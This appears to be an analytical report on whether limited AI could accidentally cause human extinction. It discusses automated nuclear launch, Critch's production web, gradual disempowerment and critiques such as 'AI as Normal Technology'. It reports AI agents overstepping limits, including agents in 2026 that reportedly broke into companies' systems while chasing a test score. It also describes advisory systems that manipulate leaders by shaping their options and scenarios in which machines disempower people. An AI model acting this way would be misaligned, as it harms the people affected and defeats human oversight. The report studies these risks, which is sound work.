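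The system might also influence leaders in less obvious ways. It could leave an option off the list it shows them, put the most aggressive option first, or underestimate how long they have to decide. A president who chose from that list would satisfy a pledge that only humans decide, and perhaps even the stronger American, British and French pledge, which covers the information behind the decision. A person could be present at every stage and still be unable to check what the system had done.

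AI in this role could be what Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, following Toby Ord, call an existential risk factor. This is something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or weakens people's ability to respond to one, without itself being the catastrophe. They add that competition between states over AI could discourage safety precautions and make conflict more likely. An advisory system would be a risk factor if it made leaders more willing to believe a false warning, but it could reduce the risk if it helped them recognise that a warning was false.

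### The premises applied to nuclear launch

The power premise is easy to satisfy. A state that can launch its missiles by sending a coded order can let a computer send the order, and the Soviet Union automated much of the process with Perimeter. The computer would need no more intelligence than Kahn's. But a state would have to choose to delegate the last step, and states have so far been reluctant to do so.

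The false alarms are about the strongest evidence for the accident premise that we could have without an actual disaster, because they came from working military systems and had trivial causes. But they support a high P(accident | power) only for a machine with a crude trigger. A system that launches only after detecting explosions could still fail, for instance by mistaking a terrorist attack or an accident with one of its own warheads for the start of a war, but this would require a rarer combination of events.

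Once missiles are in the air, a remedy is very unlikely. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile or order it to destroy itself in flight, and one fired between Russia and the United States arrives in about half an hour. The country under attack would have to decide whether to retaliate, possibly without knowing that the launch was a mistake. Any retaliation its leaders ordered would be deliberate, so people as well as machines would be continuing the war from then on. Human extinction would still be an accident in the sense used here, provided that nobody on either side wanted it.

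People can reduce the risk of a mistaken launch by keeping warheads apart from missiles, or by taking missiles off high alert so that preparing them takes hours. India has promoted a UN resolution calling for such steps since 1998. These measures would help whether the mistaken order came from a person or a machine.

Kahn's machine could kill everyone even if they all knew its rule, so the argument does not depend on opacity. Opacity does make the realistic versions more dangerous, because engineers needed several days to trace the fault of June 1980, but leaders in a crisis would have minutes. It matters most when the system only advises people, because their ability to recognise a bad warning is then the sole protection.

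The example fails on completeness. Even if the first three factors in the formula for accidental extinction all equaled one, making an automated launch certain and unstoppable, the probability of extinction would be no higher than the probability that a nuclear war kills everyone. RAND's researchers found no way for existing arsenals to do that, and even severe estimates of famine after a nuclear war leave more than a billion survivors. Kahn's machine meets the condition only because he stipulated that it would destroy all human life, and nobody is known to have built anything that could.

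## Many machines, no single culprit

A change to the environment could reach people whom a war or an epidemic would miss, and it would not have to come from a single system. Thousands of companies could each run machines that did little damage on their own but together used up or poisoned what people need to live.

### The production web

Andrew Critch, who co-developed the idea of prepotent AI, tells a story of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Technology companies start selling software that analyzes a firm's cash flow, messages and staff relations and advises its managers. The managers find that the software can run their teams. Firms that automate make deals faster, and the rest fall behind, so the software spreads to nearly every industry and replaces some chief executives.

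Mostly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities then begin trading with one another. Manufacturers join them, with robots that can build almost anything given a site, materials and electricity. These companies form what Critch calls a production web, which can operate with no input from outside. Within a few years most of them have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow for their deals, and auditors lose the payment records that would have shown what the companies were doing.

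Each company aims roughly to maximise production in its industry, but its exact goal is encoded in learned parameters that nobody can read. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm. By the time people agree that the companies are a threat, the factories are well defended and supply people's basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can survive.

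A later version in *TASRA*, which Critch wrote with Stuart Russell, leaves the ending open. In the best case, people shut the web down and then face decades of hardship and possibly famine. In the worst case, they go to war with the companies or die out before they can organise a defence.

Some of these shortages are more plausible than others. Air is about 21 per cent oxygen, and burning fuel lowers the amount by roughly 4 parts per million a year. Even at a hundred times that rate, halving the oxygen would take more than 250 years, and known reserves of fossil fuel would run out long before then. Farmland and fresh water could run out much sooner, but people might survive where the companies had no use for the land. *TASRA* also lists a damaged climate, which is more likely to affect everyone.

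### A process that continues whoever takes part

Critch uses the story to illustrate what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. It is agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter much who walks in front.

He retells the production web with the steps in different orders to show that it has the same two properties. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, the banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries relax their rules to attract business, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose influence. The result is the same each time because competition keeps rewarding whoever produces faster.

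How quickly this happens depends on how large the reward is. Let s be the automated companies' share of total output, s₀ their share at the start, and g the amount by which their yearly growth rate exceeds that of other companies. Then after t years

s/(1 − s) = s₀/(1 − s₀) × e^(g × t).

If automated companies start with 1 per cent of output, they reach 99 per cent in about 18 years when g is 0.5 and in about 184 years when g is 0.05. According to a review published with Critch's post, he assumes too much efficiency, since big companies can remain inefficient for a long time and customers may turn against automation. Both would make g smaller. A tax or a law could make g negative, which would shrink the automated share.

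Shutting down one company, or making its software safe, would leave a gap for a competitor to fill. Critch thinks such measures might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all the companies compete, but he recommends doing both. He does not think every process of this kind is bad. For example, he endorses a proposal for companies to compete at providing regulation, because it might keep up with the technology without depending on any one regulator.

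The production web would be an accident in the sense used here, although nothing in it breaks down. Critch contrasts it with a "flash war", in which two countries set up automatic retaliation and one country's detection system malfunctions. He accepts that the war could be called an accident, but says that the countries' habit of deterring threats with threats is also an essential cause. Better sensors would make the flash war less likely, but the production web has no equivalent repair.

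### Farmland for solar panels

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies ways in which AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans. It first separates cases by whether the deaths were intended. It then sorts the intentional cases by who intended the deaths, whether states, other institutions, individuals or AI itself. It calls the remaining cases "unintentional omnicide" and illustrates them with a story.

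By 2026 language models handle most business correspondence. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, and people grow fond of them. Some countries grant robots legal rights, and politicians promise to follow the advice of AI systems, which are far better than people at making policy and winning debates. In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons. They soon do almost all paid work and make up most of the world's consumers and voters.

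Landowners then earn more from solar panels and other machine infrastructure than from crops. Food runs short, and in some places machines release pollution that is toxic only to living things. People protest, but they have little money and few votes. Some turn to violence, and the machines kill them as pests. Within a few years of the world abandoning agriculture, most of the remaining humans die of starvation or other side effects of the machine economy.

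The story doesn't quite describe extinction, because only "most" of the remaining humans die and the definition of omnicide allows for survivors. The deaths also fit the word "unintentional" only loosely, since machines kill the violent protesters on purpose and many people have accepted the wider harm as necessary for progress. The famine could still count as an accident because nobody intended it, but people foresaw it.

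A bigger problem for the accident claim is that Critch and Tsimerman's story does not show that a system short of superintelligence would be enough to cause extinction. The protesters in the story lose to "intellectually and physically superior machines", and the robots can also outperform people in almost every job and in politics. Critch and Tsimerman set out to show how AI could kill nearly everyone, so they had no need to limit its abilities.

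### A version with weaker machines

In the story, the machines are superior to people, so they can take people's jobs, outbid people for land and defeat human resistance. Weaker machines could do some of this.

To take people's jobs, machines must be cheaper than people, but they don't always have to be cleverer. Power looms displaced weavers without any intelligence. But a loom can do only one job, and a displaced weaver can look for another. To leave nearly everyone without work, machines would have to do most jobs, including any new ones that people moved into. Machines that each matched an ordinary employee could do this if they cost less. They would have general intelligence but fall well short of superintelligence.

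*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk arising from many agents. It lists the AI's competence as "variable", which would allow for systems short of superintelligence. In the pathway it describes, machines displace people from their jobs, and those people can then no longer afford what they need to survive.

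The loss of income is essential to the famine. Suppose that a hectare yields y tonnes of food, that each tonne earns p after costs, and that a machine company offers rent R for the land. The owner will keep growing food as long as

p × y > R.

As fields disappear, food becomes scarce and its price, p, rises. If hungry people can pay, farming becomes profitable again and the loss of farmland stops. If they have no income, the price may never rise enough, and they starve even though the land could feed them.

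The machines would also need an enormous amount of land. If solar farms produce 10 watts per square metre on average, supplying all the energy the world uses now would take about 2 million square kilometres, equal to roughly 4 per cent of agricultural land worldwide. A machine economy would have to use about 25 times as much energy to cover all the world's agricultural land with solar farms, even if it built none elsewhere.

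Weaker machines would probably remain property, and their owners, who would receive the profits, could buy food at almost any price. A famine among people without work could kill billions without causing extinction, leaving alive the owners, their families, and anyone who grew food on land that nobody could take.

Weaker machines could not defeat a united humanity by force, but people might not unite against them. In one version of Critch's production web, governments don't attempt a shutdown because it would mean civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. Machines can also kill by following simple rules. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, states program fleets of drones to attack whenever an enemy crosses a fixed line. Each response crosses another line, and leaders who try to reverse the process look weak. The machines keep fighting until almost everyone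 is dead. The taxonomy counts this as intentional because states meant to kill their enemies, but in this report it would be an accident if nobody meant to kill everyone.

A version with weaker machines could therefore plausibly lead to mass poverty, famine or war. Killing the owners and isolated people as well would require something more, such as a lasting change to the atmosphere. The human fragility argument gives a general reason to expect such a change if machines keep transforming the Earth, but it does not specify one that these machines would cause.

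### Collapse, disempowerment and added risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. In the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until an event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover.

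The decisive and accumulative hypotheses differ partly in how many systems cause the harm. In the decisive hypothesis, the effects of one system spread everywhere at once and keep accelerating. The accumulative hypothesis involves many systems that each disrupt a few connected parts of society. Their effects combine, and each new shock is harder to absorb. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which no single emission matters much. She says the argument applies to narrower AI as well as to general and superintelligent systems.

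Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible, and people have little trust in their governments. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars that nobody has the means to stop. The attack is deliberate, so the example partly involves misuse, but the attackers need not have wanted the collapse that follows.

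Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could become worldwide, but it does not show that the collapse would be permanent, let alone that everyone would die.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any collapse. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people and are less affected by voting and consumer choice. Losing control in one area also leads to losing it in others, because whoever controls the economy can influence culture and politics.

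This disempowerment might be only relative, with people living comfortably but controlling a shrinking share of the world. It could also become absolute, with people unable to secure what they need. The argument ends with a permanent loss of human control. Kulveit and colleagues add that this loss could plausibly lead to extinction, but that would require a further step.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give the most cautious of these accounts, treating present and near-term AI as an existential risk factor. They argue that AI changes the balance of power between states, companies and citizens, and affects what people know and believe, which can make other dangers worse. In a pandemic, for instance, recommendation systems that spread false claims about vaccines could undermine the public response. AI could also add to climate change by using energy and by spreading misinformation that delays action.

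None of this requires general intelligence, and some of it has already happened. But by design, the paper gives little space to the ways AI could reduce the same dangers, so it does not show that the overall risk is higher. It also describes one outcome that AI could cause more directly, a permanent repressive regime based on surveillance, which would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction.

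| Account | What builds up | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Critch's production web | Automated companies that trade with one another | Extinction |
| The later version in *TASRA* | The same | Shutdown with hardship, war or extinction |
| Unintentional omnicide in Critch and Tsimerman | Robots' economic and political power | Death of all or almost all humans |
| *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* | Damage to social, economic and political systems | Unrecoverable collapse |
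| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions' independence from people | Permanent loss of control, possibly followed by extinction |
| Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen | Weaknesses in politics and public knowledge | Higher risk of other catastrophes, or lasting repression |

### Why people might step in

All these processes take time, which gives people many chances to interrupt them. Jedlička (2026) makes this criticism of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues in *Why do we need social singularity?* He argues that they include feedback that worsens the danger, leave out feedback that would slow it, and treat people as onlookers.

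Jedlička can point to many cases of workers resisting new technology. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise. Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread in the same way everywhere, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different laws and institutions.

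But resistance often fails. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. He also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a powerful bloc to defend it. *TASRA* points out that the oil and tobacco industries resisted regulation for years, even though people ran them. Differences between countries may not help much either. A country that kept its human workforce would protect its citizens' jobs, but it would still be exposed to whatever automated industries in other countries did to the atmosphere.

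The number of chances matters less than whether they would all fail for the same reason. Suppose that people have n chances to intervene and that each fails with probability f. Suppose also that there is a probability c of some common obstacle, such as dependence on cheap goods, that makes every attempt fail. The probability that nobody succeeds is

c + (1 − c) × fⁿ.

If there are ten chances to stop an accident and each fails half the time, the probability that all ten fail is about 1 in 1,000, provided they fail independently. If there is also a one in ten probability that a shared cause makes them all fail together, that probability rises to just over 10 per cent, and further chances would hardly reduce it.

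Jedlička's objection is strong against anyone who thinks these outcomes are likely. People would have years to notice failing harvests or rising unemployment, and at first they could stop the machines. The danger is that they would keep putting this off until it was no longer possible. *TASRA* compares humanity's possible dependence on AI to the dependence of some ants on acacia trees. The ants feed on the trees, lose the ability to digest anything else and end up protecting them.

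### Whether companies need customers

A company that kills its customers loses its market, so it may seem that no profitable economy could wipe people out. However, no single company in the production web would be killing its own customers. Suppose that a new factory would earn its owner b, and that its pollution would eventually reduce consumers' spending by L, spread evenly across n companies. The owner gains from building it whenever

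b > L/n.

If the factory earns £1 million but destroys £100 million of spending shared equally among 10,000 companies, its owner loses only £10,000 of that. Every company might therefore build such factories, even though all of them would be better off if none did. Governments regulate pollution because it creates the same problem.

This explains how companies could begin to destroy their market, but not how they would survive without one. Critch and Tsimerman solve the problem by making robots legal persons who earn and spend money. Weaker machines might not need wages, because companies could keep selling to one another without any person buying anything. For example, a mine could supply a steelworks, which would supply a truck factory, which would supply the mine.

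One objection is that somebody would have to set the companies up to pursue production for its own sake. Human owners normally want profits they can spend on food, houses and holidays, so some of the economy would keep serving them. This objection is convincing for companies whose owners remain in charge, but much weaker for companies that learned to maximise production and no longer answer to anyone.

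### What machines still need from people

Machines still depend on people for energy, parts and repairs, so they would eventually stop if everyone died. Some production loops run without people. *TASRA* gives the example of algal blooms, which feed on sunlight and materials in seawater and sometimes poison other life as a side effect. But algae grow all their own parts, while a robot depends on factories that depend on other factories, and no such industrial loop runs without human labour today.

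To see what it would take to close the loop, let k be the average number of working replacements that each machine helps to produce during its lifetime, without human labour. If there are M₀ machines when people stop helping, then after n generations there are

M₀ × kⁿ.

The machines can continue indefinitely only if k is at least 1. If k were 0.9, about 12 per cent of the machines would be left after 20 generations. If each machine lasted ten years, that would take two centuries, which is ample time to do further damage.

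In practice k might be much closer to zero. A truck factory that can make everything except tyres cannot make a working truck. If machines could do 99 per cent of the necessary tasks but nobody was left to do the rest, production would stop once the spare parts ran out. The share of jobs that machines have taken is therefore a poor guide to their independence, which depends on whether they can do every essential task.

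The machines would need to automate only part of the economy. They would not need schools, hospitals, restaurants or farms. *TASRA* builds its production web from materials, property, construction, utilities, freight and precision manufacturing. But machines would have to do everything within these industries, including unusual repairs in places not designed for robots. This would take a broad ability to solve unfamiliar problems, so the machines together would probably have general intelligence, though they could still fall short of superintelligence.

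In another scenario, Critch and Tsimerman assume for the sake of the story that by 2029 robots can mine and manufacture enough to build more robots. They do not argue that this will happen by then.

If partly automated production needed only 10,000 technicians, everyone else could starve without interrupting it. But the technicians would need food and breathable air, and if they died too, the machines would eventually stop. Until machines can run without people, this route leads to extinction only if the damage keeps killing people after the machines stop, as a large enough release of long-lived greenhouse gases might.

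## Objections to the argument as a whole

Someone can accept that every premise might be true and still think the conclusion is a poor guide to action. Some critics say the chance that all the premises are true is too small to matter. Others say that engineers already know how to prevent such accidents, or that talk of extinction takes attention away from people AI is harming now.

### Multiplying the premises

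Several steps can each be possible and still be very unlikely to happen together. The probabilities in the table are invented. Each covers a century and assumes that the premises above it hold.

| Premise | Invented probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opacity | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Accident | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| No remedy | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| Completeness | 0.001 | 0.000008 |

The final product is 1 in 125,000. Because the table includes opacity as a separate step, it covers only accidents with opaque systems. Accidents with systems that people understand would add a little to that figure.

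The result depends most on the completeness premise, which makes the product 1,000 times smaller, while the other four premises together make it 125 times smaller. Even if those four were certain, the probability of extinction would be 1 in 1,000.

The low figure for completeness reflects the evidence that wars, epidemics and famines leave survivors, but nobody knows the right value. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The middle value gives the same risk as before, 1 in 125,000. The average of the three gives about 1 in 3,700, almost entirely because of the highest value. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, warns that "means are misleading" when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, though he was estimating a different risk, a catastrophe caused by general AI that escapes human control, which he put at about 1.6 per cent. The average is still the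 right figure for someone who wants to minimise expected deaths, but the true risk is probably much lower.

### When multiplication misleads

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives the wrong result if the premises are correlated and the person choosing the numbers forgets this. For example, people might turn out to be careful or careless, with equal probability. If they are careful, the chance of a lethal accident is 2 per cent and the chance that they fail to stop it is 5 per cent. If they are careless, the chances are 18 and 35 per cent. The averages are 10 and 20 per cent, which multiply to 2 per cent, but the true chance of an unstopped accident is 3.2 per cent. It is higher because an accident is evidence that people have been careless, which raises the chance that they fail to stop it from 20 to 32 per cent.

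The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016), calls a group of such errors the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his examples is the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. An even chance at each stage would have given Trump a 1 in 64 chance of the nomination, which he won. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages without imagining how strong Trump would look after winning the earlier ones.

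Yudkowsky adds that people often forget other ways of reaching the same result, and that they avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who never goes above 80 per cent for any step cannot give a ten-step prediction more than an 11 per cent chance, even if every step is nearly certain. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims that estimates of AI takeover made this way are systematically too low.

Kaufman defends the method against Yudkowsky, who had attacked his estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replies that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps. He also points out that people commonly use the method to predict how many potential customers will buy something, and that it does much better there than a single guess. But he agrees that it is hard to imagine that a surprising early step has already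 happened and adjust the later probabilities enough.

Reluctance to use extreme numbers can also push an estimate up. If the true probability of completeness were 1 in a million, someone who wrote 1 in 100 because anything lower felt overconfident would get a result 10,000 times too high. One premise of the accident argument may be extremely improbable, so this bias could easily make the risk look larger than it is.

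There may also be several routes to extinction. If n independent routes each have probability p, the chance that at least one occurs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Ten routes to extinction, each with a probability of 1 in 125,000, would give a total of about 1 in 12,500. But a forum post, *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, describes the reverse of the error Yudkowsky identified. Someone who never assigns any route a probability below 1 per cent can list 100 routes and arrive at a total of 63 per cent.

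In practice, routes to extinction are seldom independent. Ten different computer faults might each start a nuclear war, but in every case the war would then have to kill everyone. An eleventh fault makes war more likely but no deadlier. A route that would not leave the usual survivors, such as a lasting change to the atmosphere, adds much more to the total risk of extinction.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne try to shift the burden of proof to the sceptics. They list four ways in which humanity could survive powerful AI: scientists might be unable to build it, governments might ban it, its goals might be harmless, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Any one of these would be enough, so survival depends on how reliable each is and whether they would all fail together. They argue that anyone who rules out a significant risk must be unreasonably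 confident in these protections.

This is a fair demand on people who say the risk is negligible. However, Cappelen and his co-authors count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as failures to survive, so their standard for survival is harder to meet than avoiding extinction. They would count it as a failure if only a few thousand people were left on an island, even though humans would not be extinct.

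### Whether such numbers should guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) reject this kind of calculation as a basis for government action. They ask how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. Insurers can point to past car accidents, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid strike from smaller impacts and the laws of physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. Without similar past events or such a theory, the forecaster has only their own judgement to rely on.

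These judgements differ widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and skilled general forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few people changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent. A quarter of them gave 12 per cent or more, and a quarter gave 0.25 per cent or less. The general forecasters' median was 0.38 per cent.

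A forecaster's record cannot settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never reports a figure below 1 per cent. Telling their scores apart with 95 per cent confidence would take on the order of 100 million forecasts under a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another rule. Someone could therefore exaggerate tiny risks throughout a career undetected. Underestimating can hurt a forecaster's score much more, because the first rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. An uncertain forecaster therefore has a reason to choose a high number.

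Their criticism applies to all the invented figures above, but to some more than others. Researchers can count false alarms and software failures, and model how much food would grow after a nuclear war. That is closer to calculating the effects of an asteroid impact than to guessing what a superintelligence would want. Estimating each stage separately can at least show which stages lack evidence, even if nobody should trust the final probability.

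Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities for rare or unique events can be useful to governments. She works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, so she has a professional interest in the question. According to a summary of her post, numerical forecasts let others check who has predicted AI progress accurately, and they complement tools such as scenario planning. Such checks help in judging forecasts of AI progress but not forecasts of extinction, since a good record on one is weak evidence of skill at the other.

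A stronger reply is that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can show that it is tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make a similar judgement when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. They give a political reason for treating the two sides differently, which is that people who want the state to limit others' freedom owe them a justification that reasonable people can accept. That is a good reason to demand strong evidence before banning the release of AI models, but it matters much less when the proposal is to keep a dangerous test off the internet.

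### The comparison with Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God probably does not exist, because unbelievers risk eternal damnation. Richards and his co-authors argue in their Noema essay that the case for making the prevention of extinction by superintelligence a global priority depends on a similar wager. If extinction is infinitely bad, any probability above zero makes preventing it more important than everything else.

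Richards and his co-authors point out that hardly anyone acts on the wager. A person who took it seriously would want to stop all AI research, or even bomb data centres. They suspect that most AI researchers want neither. Humanity also spends relatively little on protection from asteroids. They argue only that research on extinction should not come before more probable dangers, not that it should stop.

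The comparison is convincing against anyone who relies on infinite losses, but an argument about accidents can use finite ones. With 8.2 billion people alive and the invented probability of 1 in 125,000, the expected number of deaths from extinction is about 66,000 over the century. The same table gives a 0.8 per cent chance of a lethal accident that people fail to stop. If such an accident killed 100 million people on average, the expected number of deaths would be 800,000, about 12 times as many. On these figures, someone who counted only people alive today should worry more about accidents that leave survivors.

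The balance changes if future generations count. If extinction would prevent ten trillion people from being born, and each of them matters as much as a person alive now, the expected loss rises to 80 million lives. The comparison with Pascal is then much harder to dismiss, because the answer depends almost entirely on an invented probability and a disputed moral judgement.

Richards and his co-authors recognise one important difference from the original wager. People cannot see hell approaching, but they could watch an economy become automated and would have chances to intervene as the danger became more credible. This is a good reason to wait for more evidence when the process is slow, but not when the harm could become irreversible before anyone noticed it.

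### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI accidents are an ordinary safety engineering problem. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades and remained under human control.

On this view, the companies that develop and use AI should be mainly responsible for preventing accidents, with regulation filling the gaps. They can borrow many methods from other fields. A fail-safe puts a faulty system into a harmless state. Under the principle of least privilege, each program has access only to what it needs for its task. Designers can make actions reversible, and monitors can alert a person when a system starts behaving unusually. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, because reviewers would either approve actions without scrutiny or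 cause their companies to lose business to less careful competitors.

They also expect organisations to reject dangerous systems early. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important.

The software company Epic sold hospitals a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that appeared accurate in the company's own tests. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. In hospitals, where it had to warn doctors earlier, the program missed two-thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a reason why people adopt complex AI slowly wherever mistakes can do serious harm. The case is also evidence that a system can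 pass its maker's tests and fail in use, though the harm was limited enough for others to find and study the fault.

They acknowledge some exceptions, such as a company so large that it "might take down civilization with it", for instance if its agent controlled almost every consumer device and caused a catastrophic loss of data. They consider such concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident, and recommend spreading control among many organisations. They also exclude military AI from their analysis, so their optimism does not cover automated nuclear launch, the clearest example of how a simple system could have lethal power.

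An agent that escaped and copied itself would be misaligned in their terms, meaning that it acted against the intent of its developer or user. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk because further research might show that the true risk is zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but better measurements later ruled out an impact.

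The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of rapid AI progress, disputes six claims from *AI as Normal Technology* in its response, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. One is that advanced AI will spread slowly. This matters for accidents because slow adoption gives organisations time to find a system's faults in less dangerous work. If companies and governments adopt the system quickly, they may find the same faults after giving it control of something lethal.

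### What the incidents of 2026 add

In some respects, the attack on Hugging Face was the kind of failure that Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. OpenAI's staff had overlooked warnings and relied on isolation that failed, and both are familiar security problems. People contained the damage, and nobody died. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* warns against inflated claims about such events.

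The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents. "Normal" is less reassuring there than in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, because Perrow meant that organisations should expect such accidents rather than rely on good engineering to prevent them.

The incident also counts against several of Narayanan and Kapoor's expectations. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests three days after its agents had brought down a shared service, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that bad behaviour in a minor task would lead to an immediate shutdown and redesign. They also thought that the risks of AI arise mainly when people use it, rather than during development, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model during an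 evaluation. Finally, the agents in July broke into two companies' systems while trying to improve a test score, although Narayanan and Kapoor expected agents trained to maximise a single score over a long period to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings.

Safety engineering also relies on people hearing about failures. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites two more incidents that came to light later as examples of the danger of underreporting: one in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software, and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. Airlines can learn from one another's crashes because investigators publish what they find. If AI companies keep quiet about their accidents, each may have to learn only from its own. Kahn (2026) concluded in *Fortune* that every company using agents should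 rethink how it secures them.

Kapoor and Narayanan had already made some concessions before the July attack. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026, they wrote that they did not expect a smooth transition, and that AI-assisted cyberattacks would put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They recommend resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm wherever it starts. But they admit that the US government is bad at the coordinated policymaking this would require.

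Their model is the early internet, where fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading websites. Attackers had the advantage for a while, until people improved browsers, operating systems and the way they distributed updates. That history is encouraging about damage that people can repair, but when damage is irreversible, resilience has to keep some people alive. Food stores and self-sufficient communities would not stop an accident, but they would make extinction less likely.

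The incidents of 2026 therefore support Narayanan and Kapoor's advice better than their predictions. The attack does not show that ordinary engineering is inadequate, because stricter isolation and a prompt response to the early warnings might well have prevented it. But a leading AI company failed to take these measures in time, even though it had good commercial reasons to take them.

### If only superintelligence could kill everyone

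Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make almost the opposite criticism of the accident argument. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that AI far more capable than people would destroy humanity. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane report that one of the reasons given in the book is much the same as the opacity premise, though Yudkowsky and Soares use it to support a conclusion about superintelligence.

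Engineers usually learn from failures. Aircraft became safer because investigators studied each crash and designers changed the next model. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people could not learn this way from a superintelligence that went wrong, because the first serious failure would kill everyone. A disaster caused by a weaker system might be terrible, but it would leave survivors who could work out what happened. It would not threaten extinction, so people who concentrated on it would be preparing for the wrong danger.

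The evidence on completeness largely supports them, including RAND's conclusion that extinction would require an actor that was trying to cause it.

If a process will kill everyone and cannot be reversed, people get no second chance to prevent it, however unintelligent the system that started it. For example, automated factories could cause extinction without being intelligent if they released enough long-lived greenhouse gas to make the Earth uninhabitable. An argument about what a superintelligence would do therefore cannot settle whether a weaker system could cause extinction. Cappelen and his co-authors also think that systems of roughly human-level intelligence could threaten humanity, although they include outcomes short of extinction in that threat.

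Survivors might also fail to learn the right lesson. After a nuclear war, the people who understood the command system might be dead and its records destroyed, and the survivors would be busy finding food. Even without such destruction, learning can be slow, as OpenAI's missed warnings showed. If a team repairs each fault only after it has done some damage, we have little reason to think the team would prevent a fault that nobody could survive.

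Smaller accidents might still help humanity avoid larger ones. Cappelen and his co-authors suggest using smaller accidents to win support for a ban on more powerful AI. They also explain that a ban would be difficult because the whole world would have to agree to it, while every country and company would want the benefits of continuing. An accident in one country might persuade its citizens but have much less influence on its rivals.

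The disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is mostly about the completeness premise. They can accept that limited systems will cause accidents, even some that kill millions. To answer Yudkowsky and Soares, someone would have to describe a process that a limited system could plausibly start or sustain, and that would reach everyone without being directed at them. Powerful greenhouse gases are the best candidate so far, but nobody has shown how a limited system would come to release enough of them unnoticed or unopposed.

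### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

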